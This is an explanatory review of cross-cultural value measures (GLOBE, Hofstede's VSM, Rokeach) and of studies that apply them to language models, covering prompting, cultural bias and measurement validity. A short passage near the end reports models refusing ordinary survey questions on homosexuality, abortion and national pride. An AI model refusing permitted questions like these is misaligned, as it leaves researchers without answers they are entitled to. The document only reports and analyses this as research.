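Two questions can also differ in what they ask people to judge. GLOBE, the international survey of managers, measured nine dimensions twice. One set of questions asked how things are in the respondent's society, which the researchers called practices, and the other asked how things should be, which they called values. For example, managers said whether their society spells out its requirements in detail so that citizens know what to do, and whether it should. The two sets of country scores correlated as follows:

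| GLOBE dimension | Correlation between "as is" and "should be" |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.62 |
| Institutional collectivism | −0.61 |
| Power distance | −0.43 |
| Future orientation | −0.41 |
| Humane orientation | −0.32 |
| Performance orientation | −0.28 |
| Assertiveness | −0.26 |
| In-group collectivism | 0.21 (not significant) |
| Gender egalitarianism | 0.32 |

This is surprising if people build the kind of society they value. Hofstede argued that the managers could not really describe their society, because few people know enough about other societies to compare them. Instead, he thought, they criticized it, so someone who believed in clear rules would complain that there were too few. He thought the two positive correlations concerned relations between men and women and between parents and children, which everyone knows well.

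Hofstede also distinguished the desired, which people want for themselves, from the desirable, which they think people in general ought to want. The two can conflict. In countries where IBM employees preferred a more directive boss, they also agreed more often that employees should have more say in management's decisions. He argued that his questions mostly measured the desired, while GLOBE's "should be" questions measured the desirable.

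Hofstede reanalyzed the 18 GLOBE scores and found that, for five of the nine dimensions, the "as is" and "should be" scores loaded on the same factor with opposite signs. For uncertainty avoidance, the loadings were 0.90 and −0.87. He interpreted each pair of scores as two sides of the same sentiment. But the factor analysis largely restates the negative correlations between the two sets of scores, so it can't show whether the managers' descriptions were biased.

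The GLOBE editors had also noticed the negative correlations. In their 2004 book, they concluded that the relation between values and practices is nonlinear, differs between dimensions and runs in both directions. That conclusion is consistent with many explanations, but it doesn't show why so many of the correlations are negative.

In 2009 Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn proposed a more specific explanation, diminishing marginal value. The more people have of something, the less they usually value a bit more of it. Suppose the total value of clear rules is *a* ln *q*, where *q* is the amount a society has and *a* is how much its people care about them. The marginal value of rules is then *a*/*q*. A society with *a* = 6 and *q* = 6 cares more about rules than one with *a* = 4 and *q* = 2, but the marginal value is 1 in the first society and 2 in the second. If "should be" answers measure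 how much people want more rules, the society that cares more about rules will get the lower score.

This explanation resembles Peng, Nisbett and Wong's suggestion that people value what they lack. It can hold even if the managers described their societies accurately, but only if they read "should" as "should more than now". If they had named the ideal level instead, satisfied managers would have given similar answers to both questions. The explanation also allows positive correlations if societies differ much more in how much they care about something than in how much of it they have. That may be true of gender equality, but someone would have to measure it separately.

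The evidence on uncertainty avoidance fits Maseland and van Hoorn's account fairly well. GLOBE's "as is" scores correlated with Hofstede's at −0.62, so managers in countries with high scores on his index tended to say their societies lacked clear requirements. Hofstede attributed their answers to subjective perception. But people in those countries also have less confidence in politics and the courts, so the managers may have been accurately describing institutions that worked badly.

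Anyone who uses GLOBE scores has to choose between the "as is" and "should be" sets, and the choice can change the conclusion. For power distance, the "as is" scores correlate with Hofstede's at 0.57, while the "should be" scores are almost unrelated to his. For uncertainty avoidance, if both sets of scores are normally distributed, switching from one to the other would reverse the order of about 71% of pairs of countries.

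## How are these measures applied to language models, and what do the studies report?

Researchers who give Hofstede's questionnaire to a language model have only one respondent, so they ask it the same questions many times and treat each run as a separate person. They then calculate scores with the VSM formulas and look for the country with the most similar published scores. When the prompt mentions no country, the newer models usually score closest to the United States, and telling them to answer as someone from another country moves their scores only part of the way toward that country's. But many models give middling answers, which would put any respondent fairly close to several countries, so a close match can be weak evidence that a model resembles one country in particular.

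### The usual procedure

Two papers from the University of Virginia illustrate the steps. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave the 24 scored questions of the VSM 2013 to eight models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Opus 4. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tested six DeepSeek and GPT models in English and Simplified Chinese. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.)

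Researchers start by rewording the questions, because models don't always answer questions about themselves. In the English–Chinese study, "Do you feel" became "Does the average person feel". The new wording produces answers, but it changes the question from what the respondent values to what the respondent thinks other people value, much like GLOBE's "as is" questions.

Researchers next choose what to tell the model about its identity. They can mention no country, change only the language of the questions, or tell the model to answer as a person from a named country, a method called cultural prompting.

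Researchers then repeat the questionnaire. In the eight-model study, each model answered the 24 questions 50 times under each of seven conditions (no country, plus six named countries), giving 8,400 answers per model and 67,200 in total. Luther and Brown chose 50 based on Hofstede's advice on human samples. They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to the maximum so that answers would vary as people's do.

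Other researchers handle variation differently. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues set the temperature to zero and asked each question only three times. The prompts in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) include a simulated background identity.

Finally, researchers put the average answers into the VSM formulas and compare the results with the published scores. Luther and Brown add up the differences on the six dimensions:

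$$D = \sum_{d=1}^{6} |s_d - h_d|$$

Here $s_d$ is the model's score on dimension *d* and $h_d$ is the country's published score. They call an average difference of up to 15 points per dimension (90 in total) strong alignment, and one of 15 to 20 points (up to 120 in total) soft alignment. For comparison, the published scores of the United States and China differ by 236 points in total.

These totals depend on the constant *C* in each formula. In the eight-model study, Luther and Brown chose the constants to center the scores on each dimension on 50 across all models and conditions. A model's distance from the United States therefore depends partly on which other models were in the study. Moving each constant by 10 points could change a total by up to 60 points.

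### The first studies

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein ran the earliest of these tests, before ChatGPT was released, in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022). They took their definition of a value from Rokeach and their questions from the VSM and the World Values Survey. They tested three models designed to fill in blanks (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R), so they turned each question into a sentence with a missing word, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is …", and compared the probabilities each model gave to "important" and "unimportant". They did this in 13 languages, each representing one country.

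None of the 18 correlations between the models' answers and Hofstede's country scores (six dimensions for each of three models) was significant. With 13 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.56 in either direction to be significant, and the largest was −0.44. Nine were positive and nine negative, as one would expect if the models' answers were unrelated to the country scores.

A year later, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, asked ChatGPT how the average American, Chinese, German, Japanese or Spanish person would answer. They concluded that ChatGPT aligned strongly with American culture. Their main evidence was a correlation of 0.70 between ChatGPT's scores for Americans and the published American scores on Hofstede's six dimensions, but with only six pairs this is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12).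 With another English wording, the correlation was 0.41.

This correlation also depends on the constants, because it compares a country's six dimensions with one another. Cao and colleagues set all the constants to zero, which left many scores negative. Adding 100 points to long-term orientation, enough to make all of ChatGPT's scores on that dimension positive, would lower the American correlation from 0.70 to about 0.06.

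Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *CDEval*, thought 24 questions were too few, so they had GPT-4 write new ones, which people then checked. The final set has 2,953 questions about everyday situations, each with two options that represent opposite ends of a Hofstede dimension. Most of the 17 models tested leaned toward low power distance, low masculinity, long-term orientation and indulgence. GPT-3.5 was most similar to the United States whether the questions were in English, German or Chinese. To make this comparison, Wang and colleagues equated choosing the individualist option 60% of the time with a published individualism score of 60, although nothing in Hofstede's method supports that conversion.

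### How American are the answers when the prompt names no country?

The study of eight models found that five were closest to the United States. Its newest models date from 2025, and labs have since released several stronger generations.

| Model | Closest of the six countries | Total distance | Average per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | 52 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87 | 15 |
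| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | 97 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 108 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Iran | 68 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 89 | 15 |
| Mistral Large | None within 120 points | – | – |

Llama and GPT-4 probably aligned with Iran because their answers and Iran's scores are both middling, rather than because the models had absorbed Iranian values. A respondent who scored exactly 50 on every dimension would differ from India's scores on Hofstede's published list by a total of 70 points, from Iran's by 79, France's by 97, the United States' by 109, Japan's by 141 and China's by 159. By Luther and Brown's thresholds, this respondent would align strongly with India and Iran, and softly with France and the United States.

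GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 fit this pattern well, since both were closest to Iran, then India, then France. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were about as far from the United States as the imaginary respondent who gave neutral answers. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5 and, by a smaller margin, DeepSeek-V3 were closer to the United States than that respondent.

The English–Chinese study supports the result for these three models but not the exact distances. When prompted in English with no country specified, DeepSeek-V3 was 69 points from the United States, DeepSeek-V3.1 was 76 and GPT-5 was 77. DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore looked slightly less American than DeepSeek-V3 in this study, but much more American in the other. The two studies used different wordings, numbers of runs and constants, any of which could have caused the reversal.

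Which country a model appears closest to also depends on which countries are compared. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) gave ten models 63 items from the VSM and the World Values Survey in 11 languages. The models were biased toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The eight-model study did not include the Netherlands or Germany among its six countries, so a model with exactly the Dutch scores would have come out closest to the United States, at a distance of 109 points, followed by France at 125.

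Japan's place on this list is harder to explain, because Japan and China were the two countries furthest from the models in the eight-model study. The World Values Survey items may be the reason. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté report that all the models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but took progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance. "American" may therefore be too specific a label for the models' default answers, which resemble those of several rich countries.

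### What changes when the prompt names a country?

In the eight-model study, cultural prompting brought seven of the eight models closer overall to the countries they were supposed to represent. The eighth, Llama 3.1, moved further away in five of six cases. Mistral Large improved the most, largely because it had started furthest from the six countries. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved the second most, with its average distance from the countries falling from 29 points per dimension to 22. The paper reports this 24% drop as 31% because it divides by the lower total. GPT-4, the oldest of the OpenAI models, ended up closest to the six countries, at an average distance of 19 points per dimension.

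Naming the country reduced the models' combined distance by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but increased it by 4% for Iran and 14% for France.

When the eight models answered as French people, all of them were closer to the American scores than to the French ones, with an average distance of 114 points from the United States and 186 from France. When they answered as Americans, their average distance from the United States was 112 points. The models gave either nearly the same answers for both countries or different answers that were about equally close to the American scores.

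Prompted models can also exaggerate the differences between countries. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied their answers most from country to country, yet neither was among the three most accurate models. Japan has one of the highest published masculinity scores (95), but the models gave it a low one even when they answered as Japanese people. Later surveys of people haven't confirmed the masculinity dimension, so this mismatch doesn't show that the models were wrong about Japan.

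The 2025 version of *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* covers older models and reports less benefit from naming a country. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered the VSM five times each as people from the United States, China and an Arab country. For each dimension, the researchers compared each model's ranking of the three regions with the ranking in the published scores, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Tau averaged 0.11 for GPT-4, −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and −0.73 for Llama 2. When the prompts differed only in language and named no country, tau was again 0.11 for GPT-4 and was −0.06 for GPT-3.5.

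Three regions can be ordered in only six ways, so these figures are very noisy. A random order would misplace each region about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4 misplaced China on 33% of the dimensions and the United States on 100%, and the paper concludes from this that the model understood Chinese culture better than American culture. Averaged over the three models, the error rate for China was 67%, the same as chance, while the rates for the United States (81%) and the Arab countries (82%) were somewhat worse than chance.

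A broader test comes from Sukiennik and colleagues, who told ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, and did so in 20 languages. The models' scores for all the countries were bunched together near the middle of the scale. India therefore seemed to be the best match at first, simply because its published scores are close to the average of the 20 countries. To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues devised a "deviation ratio":

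$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average difference between the country's scores and the 20-country average}}{\text{average difference between the country's scores and the model's}}$$

A model that gave the 20-country average for everyone would get a ratio of 1. The ratio was above 1 for only five countries: the United States (1.99), Germany (1.13), Japan (1.03), India (1.02) and Spain (1.02). For the other 15, including China (0.87), Egypt (0.80) and Bangladesh (0.59), the models' answers as a local person were less accurate than the 20-country average would have been.

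This is the best evidence of an American advantage in these studies, because neutral answers can't produce a ratio of 1.99. It shows that models reproduce the American scores much better than other countries' when asked to. Every prompt named a country, so the result doesn't show how models answer when none is named.

### Does the language of the questions matter?

Changing the language has some effect, but usually less than naming the country. The table gives the average distance per dimension for the six models in the English–Chinese study, calculated from the totals that Luther and Brown report.

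| Prompt | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 18 | 37 |
| English, with the country named | 19 | 26 |
| Chinese, no country | 24 | 32 |
| Chinese, with the country named | 24 | 29 |

The models' answers were closest to the Chinese scores when the prompt was in English and told them to answer as Chinese people. Giving the same instruction in Chinese made the match slightly worse. Even the best prompt for China left the models further from the Chinese scores than they were from the American scores with no special prompting.

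The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-4.1 came within 89 points of China (15 per dimension) when prompted in Chinese with no country named. When prompted in English, GPT-4 was closer to China (128 points away) than to the United States (192). Neither DeepSeek model was closer to China than to the United States under any of the six prompts.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested more languages and models and reached the same two conclusions. Naming the country improved the match more than changing the language did, and combining the two was no better than naming the country in English. Neither method removed the bias toward the four favored countries.

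### Do models resemble the country that built them?

The DeepSeek results suggest that a model's answers don't necessarily reflect the values of the country where its developers work. Sukiennik and colleagues found the same with five American and five Chinese models. The Chinese models matched the American scores better than the American models did, whether the questions were in English or Chinese. Both groups matched the American scores better than the Chinese scores.

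Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 281 statements from the debate website Kialo because they wanted ones that people really argue about. GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models labelled each statement with the Hofstede dimensions it was relevant to, and rated agreement with it from −2 to +2 on each. Four people checked 56 statements and confirmed 95% of the relevance labels, but they often disagreed with one another about the ratings.

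Two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B) gave agree-or-disagree answers to a set of statements. For example, the American models' answers tended to support banning unpaid internships, while the Chinese models' answers tended to oppose it, which fits China's higher power distance. On all six of Hofstede's dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as the two countries. Switching between English and Chinese made little difference.

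Their comparison of the two groups includes only statements on which the American and Chinese models responded differently, which makes the gap look larger than it is. If the groups had agreed on 250 of the 281 statements, the comparison would be based on the other 31. The filter doesn't determine the direction of the differences, though. If the six dimensions were independent, the direction would match that of the countries on all six by chance one time in 64. But they aren't independent, because one statement can count toward several dimensions. The comparison also included only two models per country.

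Both findings can be true. The answers of American and Chinese models may be closer to the American scores overall and similar on most questions, but still differ in the expected direction on the few others.

### Asking for advice

In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested models with requests for advice, because people are more likely to ask a model for advice than to give it a survey about bosses. They wrote 50 requests for each of the five Hofstede dimensions other than indulgence. In one, a parent asks whether two children fighting over toys should compete or negotiate for them. Five models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ and Gemma) had to choose one option, either as someone "proudly and thoroughly" from one of 36 countries or in that country's language.

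Kharchenko and colleagues then measured the correlation between the countries' scores and how often each model chose one of the options. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations among the five models.

| Dimension | Country named | Only the language changed |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.18 to 0.46 | −0.13 to 0.48 |
| Masculinity | 0.02 to 0.26 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.03 to 0.39 | −0.35 to 0.04 |
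| Long-term orientation | −0.11 to 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.03 |
| Power distance | −0.49 to 0.14 | −0.40 to 0.02 |

Again, naming the country worked better than changing the language, at least for individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. The models did best on individualism, the dimension that surveys of people support most strongly, but even there the country scores explained at most about a fifth of the variation in the advice.

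It is unclear which of these correlations are significant. The text mentions only one significant result, a correlation of 0.71 for GPT-4o's advice on individualism in widely used languages, but the table marks most correlations as significant, including one of −0.03. A correlation that small can reach the marked level only with thousands of cases, so the calculation probably treated each answer, rather than each country, as a case. With the 36 countries as cases, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.33 to reach that level.

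The result for Japan depends on which country scores researchers use. Kharchenko and colleagues used The Culture Factor's revised list, where Japan and the United States have similar individualism scores. They found that models gave collectivist advice for Japan and individualist advice for the United States, and suspected that inaccurate training data was the cause. On Hofstede's original list, Japan scores 46 and the United States 91, so the same advice would have counted as a success.

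### Where the studies agree and disagree

| Study | No country named | Country named | Language changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* | Tested only with the language changed | No improvement for GPT-4; GPT-3.5 got worse | About as good as chance |
| Luther and Brown, eight models | Five closest to the US, two to Iran | Seven models improved; France and Iran got worse | Not tested |
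| Luther and Brown, English and Chinese | Much closer to the US than to China, except GPT-4 | Large improvement for China in English | Smaller improvement for China |
| Rigouts Terryn and Bulté | Biased toward the Netherlands, Germany, the US and Japan | Improves the match but doesn't remove the bias | Improves it less |
| Sukiennik and colleagues | Not tested | US matched far better than the other 19 countries | The country's own language usually helps |
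| Kharchenko and colleagues | Tested only with the language changed | Weak to moderate match on individualism | Less consistent |
| Negru and colleagues | US and Chinese models differ as the two countries do | Not tested | Little effect |

The studies agree most about prompting: naming a country usually affects a model's answers more than changing the language does, but neither method gets models to reproduce most countries' scores accurately. The studies disagree on whether a model's country of origin matters. The size of the American bias is also uncertain, because it depends on which countries are compared and how the researchers treat neutral answers.

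### Rokeach's values as material for benchmarks

Developers of language model benchmarks use Rokeach's survey differently, drawing on its values and those of other theorists to decide which topics a test should cover. D2VBench and VALCON, two 2026 benchmarks from the same laboratory at Tianjin University, both start from a list of 158 value concepts that the researchers compiled from the work of Rokeach, Schwartz, the psychologist Abraham Maslow and the philosopher Max Scheler. The list's three main branches are survival, social order and the progress of civilization. Rokeach's equality and freedom, for example, belong under social order.

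In *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned the list into 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer wants to switch to safer products because of a coming government ban, but the dealer's father objects and competitors threaten a boycott. The model being tested describes what it would do and why. Two other models match its answer to one or more of four prepared actions and check how many relevant points it covers, such as risks, responsibilities and practical obstacles. The action that human annotators consider most consistent with "universal values" counts 1.5 times as much as the others.

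GPT-5.1 had the highest average of the eight models, about 66 out of 100, and Doubao-seed-1.6 had the lowest, about 55. These scores mostly reflect how thoroughly a model discusses a dilemma. They don't show whether a model puts freedom above security, the kind of priority Rokeach's ranking was designed to measure.

*VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same list to test whether models apply a principle consistently. A model is told to write examples that comply with the principle or violate it. Then, without seeing those instructions, it judges whether each example complies. Among the 24 models tested, GPT-5.1's judgments matched its instructions in 99.8% of cases and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct's in only 71%. Wu and colleagues audited 200 mismatches and attributed 82% to examples that didn't follow the instructions and 15% to wrong judgments. So the test largely measures how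 well a model can write a violation on request.

In a check more relevant to culture, they had four models answer ten World Values Survey questions as citizens of China, the United States or Portugal, in Chinese and in English, and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They then repeated this with relevant principles from the list added to each question. On average across the models, this moved the answers toward secular-rational and self-expression values in all six combinations of country and language, even though the list is partly based on Rokeach's values, which he wanted to apply everywhere.

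## Do the scores mean anything when a language model is the respondent?

A language model's scores on Hofstede's dimensions are a poor guide to where the model ranks among countries. Hofstede designed the VSM to average the answers of many different people, but 50 runs of one model are still one respondent. The scores also depend on a constant the researcher chooses, and a one-point change in a single answer can move a model past more than 30 countries. Rankings of models against one another are more stable, at least at the top and bottom. Only weak evidence suggests that a model's questionnaire answers predict its behavior elsewhere.

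### Many runs of one respondent

People in the same country differ, so an average over many of them describes the group better than one person could. Runs of a model differ because the software picks each word partly at random. More runs give a more precise estimate of how one model answers one prompt, but not of how it would answer if the prompt were worded differently.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, provide data on how little the repetitions add. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, and most of the models answered each scenario 30 times with the temperature at zero. If *n* answers to the same question correlate at ρ, they carry as much information as

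$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. The median ρ was 0.985, so 30 runs were worth about 1.01 answers. A higher temperature makes the runs differ more, but the added variety is randomness within one model, not variety among people.

A model could in principle stand in for a population, because it learned from the writing of millions of people. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, cite work by Argyle and colleagues in which GPT-3 reproduced the distribution of answers to an American election survey. Argyle and colleagues put people's demographic characteristics into the prompts, so different prompts represented different people. Luther and Brown instead repeated one prompt 50 times, which does not represent different people. Even varied prompts may not be enough, since Abdurahman and colleagues, also cited by Nguyen and Ahmad,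 found that models' answers vary too little.

The VSM also requires matched samples, but a model has no age, job or schooling to match with those of IBM's staff. Researchers often reword the questions for the model, so it takes a different survey from the one people took.

Finally, the questions on a scale should vary together across the group that researchers compare. Researchers who compare models need to check this across a set of models, because runs of a single model can't show it. The current VSM questions barely vary together even across countries, so there is little reason to expect them to do so across models.

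### Where does a model's score fall among countries?

Suppose a model answers 2 to questions 02 (a respected boss) and 07 (being consulted), and 3 to questions 20 (fear of contradicting the boss) and 23 (avoiding two bosses), in all 50 runs. Its power distance score is 35(2 − 2) + 25(3 − 3) + *C*, which equals *C*. If a reworded prompt leads it to call consultation "of moderate importance" (3) instead of "very important" (2), the score rises by 35 points. The table shows where the model would fall on Hofstede's published list for three values of *C*.

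| Constant | Consultation "very important" | Consultation "of moderate importance" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20, between Denmark (18) and New Zealand (22) | 55, just above Japan (54) |
| 40 | 40, the same as the United States | 75, just above Singapore (74) |
| 60 | 60, the same as South Korea and Greece | 95, just above the Philippines (94) |

With a constant of 40, the change moves the model past more than 30 countries, including Italy, Japan, South Korea and France. If one person in a sample of 50 made the same change, the sample's score would move by only 0.7 points. A model's 50 runs are likely to change together because they all use the same prompt.

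Anchoring, the manual's method for placing a new sample on the published list, does not work here because nobody can match a model with the people of an anchor country. It is simpler to give a model and several human samples the same questions and compare the results directly. The constant then cancels out, and the answers IBM employees gave around 1970 no longer matter. Gerlach and Eriksson's data from 57 countries would allow this comparison for three of the six dimensions, though only on scales whose questions hardly correlate with one another.

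### Does the format of the question change the answer?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether models' answers stay the same after changes in question format that should not matter. They gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text.

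These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the questions had four options, so moving to the next option is a shift of 0.33. If about a third of the answers moved by one option in the same direction, the overall shift would therefore be about 0.114.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues looked for preferences without asking the models about values. For each of Hofstede's dimensions, GPT-4o rewrote 100 job application letters in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then rated which version they preferred, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows how much the average preference changed when the prompt gave the model a different role (hiring manager, applicant or career coach) and when it asked for reasons before the rating. An asterisk marks changes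 that chance is unlikely to explain (*p* < 0.01).

| Dimension | Different role | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term orientation | 0.37* | 0.77* |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.34* | 0.30 |
| Individualism | 0.29* | 0.18 |
| Masculinity | 0.09 | 0.28* |
| Indulgence | 0.06 | 0.49* |
| Power distance | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two columns use different statistics, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. Preferences on power distance hardly changed, while those on long-term orientation depended heavily on how the researchers asked. But a hiring manager may have good reasons to prefer a different letter than an applicant would, so a change of role may be relevant to the answer. Reversing the answer options is a cleaner test because it doesn't change what the question means.

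Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, also found that models' answers depend on the order of the options. They told five models to answer as a person from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States. When GPT-4o answered in English as a Bangladeshi, it matched the national survey result on eight of the ten World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. With the options in reverse order, it matched on four.

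Kabir and colleagues also let the models answer in their own words. GPT-4o then assigned each answer to a survey option, and its choices agreed with the researchers' own in about 96% of a sample of 200. The researchers concluded that models align better with cultures when they don't have to pick an option. For the VSM, they measured alignment by the rank correlation between a model's scores on the six dimensions and the country's published scores. The table gives the averages over the five models for English prompts, calculated from the paper's results.

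| Country | Usual options | Reversed options | Open, must take a clear stance | Open, free expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Bangladesh | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Germany | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

Every model's open answers matched the American scores much better. The match did not improve for Bangladesh, and for Germany the correlation rose only from negative to about zero. The data therefore support the narrower conclusion that models come closer to the American scores when they answer freely as Americans.

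Even that is uncertain. Kabir and colleagues chose rank correlations because Hofstede's constants are not public, but rank correlations depend on the constants too, as does the correlation that Cao and colleagues reported for ChatGPT. With six dimensions, a correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant. Of the 100 different correlations that Kabir and colleagues report, including those for prompts in German and Bengali, three did, about as many as chance would produce.

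They also checked how well the models ordered the three countries on each dimension, and counted 58% of the results for open answers and 33% of those for fixed options as significant. But with three countries, a perfect order occurs by chance one time in six, so no single result can be significant. Their World Values Survey results for Bengali prompts are unusable because, for all five models, the figures for three of the formats repeat the English figures for other formats. This looks like a copying error.

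Adding a neutral option can also lead researchers to a very different conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model had to favor one of two countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair among 11 countries. This doesn't prove that the model is unbiased, since a person can also call all lives equal and still favor some when forced to choose.

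### Can a few dimensions or a prompt stand for a culture?

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few of Hofstede's dimensions are enough to predict the others. Each of the five models answered the VSM as people from 13 countries. They grouped the 65 resulting country profiles by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer dimensions and measured how similar the groupings were. With only one or two dimensions, the similarity was close to chance.

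This result is a reason not to call a model "culturally aligned" with a country just because it matches that country on one or two dimensions. It is a weak argument against using models as respondents, because groupings based on the published human scores were no easier to predict. If the dimensions are distinct, a country's masculinity score shouldn't predict its uncertainty avoidance.

Khan and colleagues tested cultural prompting by having the models answer the 180 opinion questions as people from 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the national averages as those averages were from one another. Software that adjusted the prompts using half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. The researchers describe the answers as erratic and unlike those of humans.

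Part of the gap is unavoidable when a single respondent's answers are compared with averages over many people. If individual answers within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, a randomly chosen citizen would also be two to three times as far from the national averages as those averages are from one another. The ratio of 1.94 is therefore not evidence that the model's answers are unlike a human's, but the ratio of 6.14 is too large to explain this way.

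Khan and colleagues don't consider such evaluations "fundamentally invalid", and they accept that results may be stable in particular cases. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and look for conditions under which their results don't hold.

### Is the noise larger than the differences between models?

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to separate random variation from real differences. They gave 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model *m* and question *q*:

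$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The first term, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt runs ten times with different random seeds. The second, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instructions, which combine three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". The denominator, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the average of the group.

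Three of the 120 pairs of models and questions had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Of the other 117, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1, including 14 with a ratio above 2. The median was 0.87 and the maximum was 5.56. Larger and more expensive models were not always more reliable. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The name $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is misleading because the quantity measures differences between models, not between cultures. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer to a question, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio high, even if that answer were far from most countries' averages. The 42% therefore applies to comparing models with each other, not to comparing a model with a country.

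The ratio is also a strict test. Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 across seeds and 0.8 across prompts, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1. Adding the two sources of noise gives a ratio of 1.2, which fails. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give 0.89 and pass. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound. Averaging over many prompts would reduce the noise further, so the high ratios are mainly a warning against relying on one prompt.

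Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, a shift that Nguyen and Ahmad compare to the distance between countries. Under the neutral tone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were about 3.1 units apart, so tone can matter nearly as much as the choice between these two models. But the same changes in tone moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1 units.

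Despite this noise, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including the three Qwen models from China, fell in its self-expression half under the neutral tone. This agrees with earlier findings of a Western lean, so the general direction is much better established than any model's exact position. But Nguyen and Ahmad gave all the instructions in English, so the lean could be weaker in other languages.

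Refusals are another problem. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. These questions distinguish countries especially well, so leaving them out removes much of what the map measures.

Kabir and colleagues instead think refusals accurately reflect societies that treat some topics as private. In the open formats, 5% to 7% of the answers for Germany and the United States took no usable position, often on God or abortion, while every answer for Bangladesh took one. Safety training is a simpler explanation, since Llama refused even when no country was mentioned, but it alone wouldn't explain why the refusals disappeared for Bangladesh.

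### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

A model's answers can be perfectly consistent and still not reveal a trait. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models 29 measures of personality and risk-taking, but no survey of values. Many of the measures contain pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second.

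People who agree with statements describing a trait mostly disagree with statements describing its opposite. Among about 21,000 human respondents, average answers to the two kinds of statements correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait. Across the 56 models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, because some models tended to agree with both kinds and others tended to reject both.

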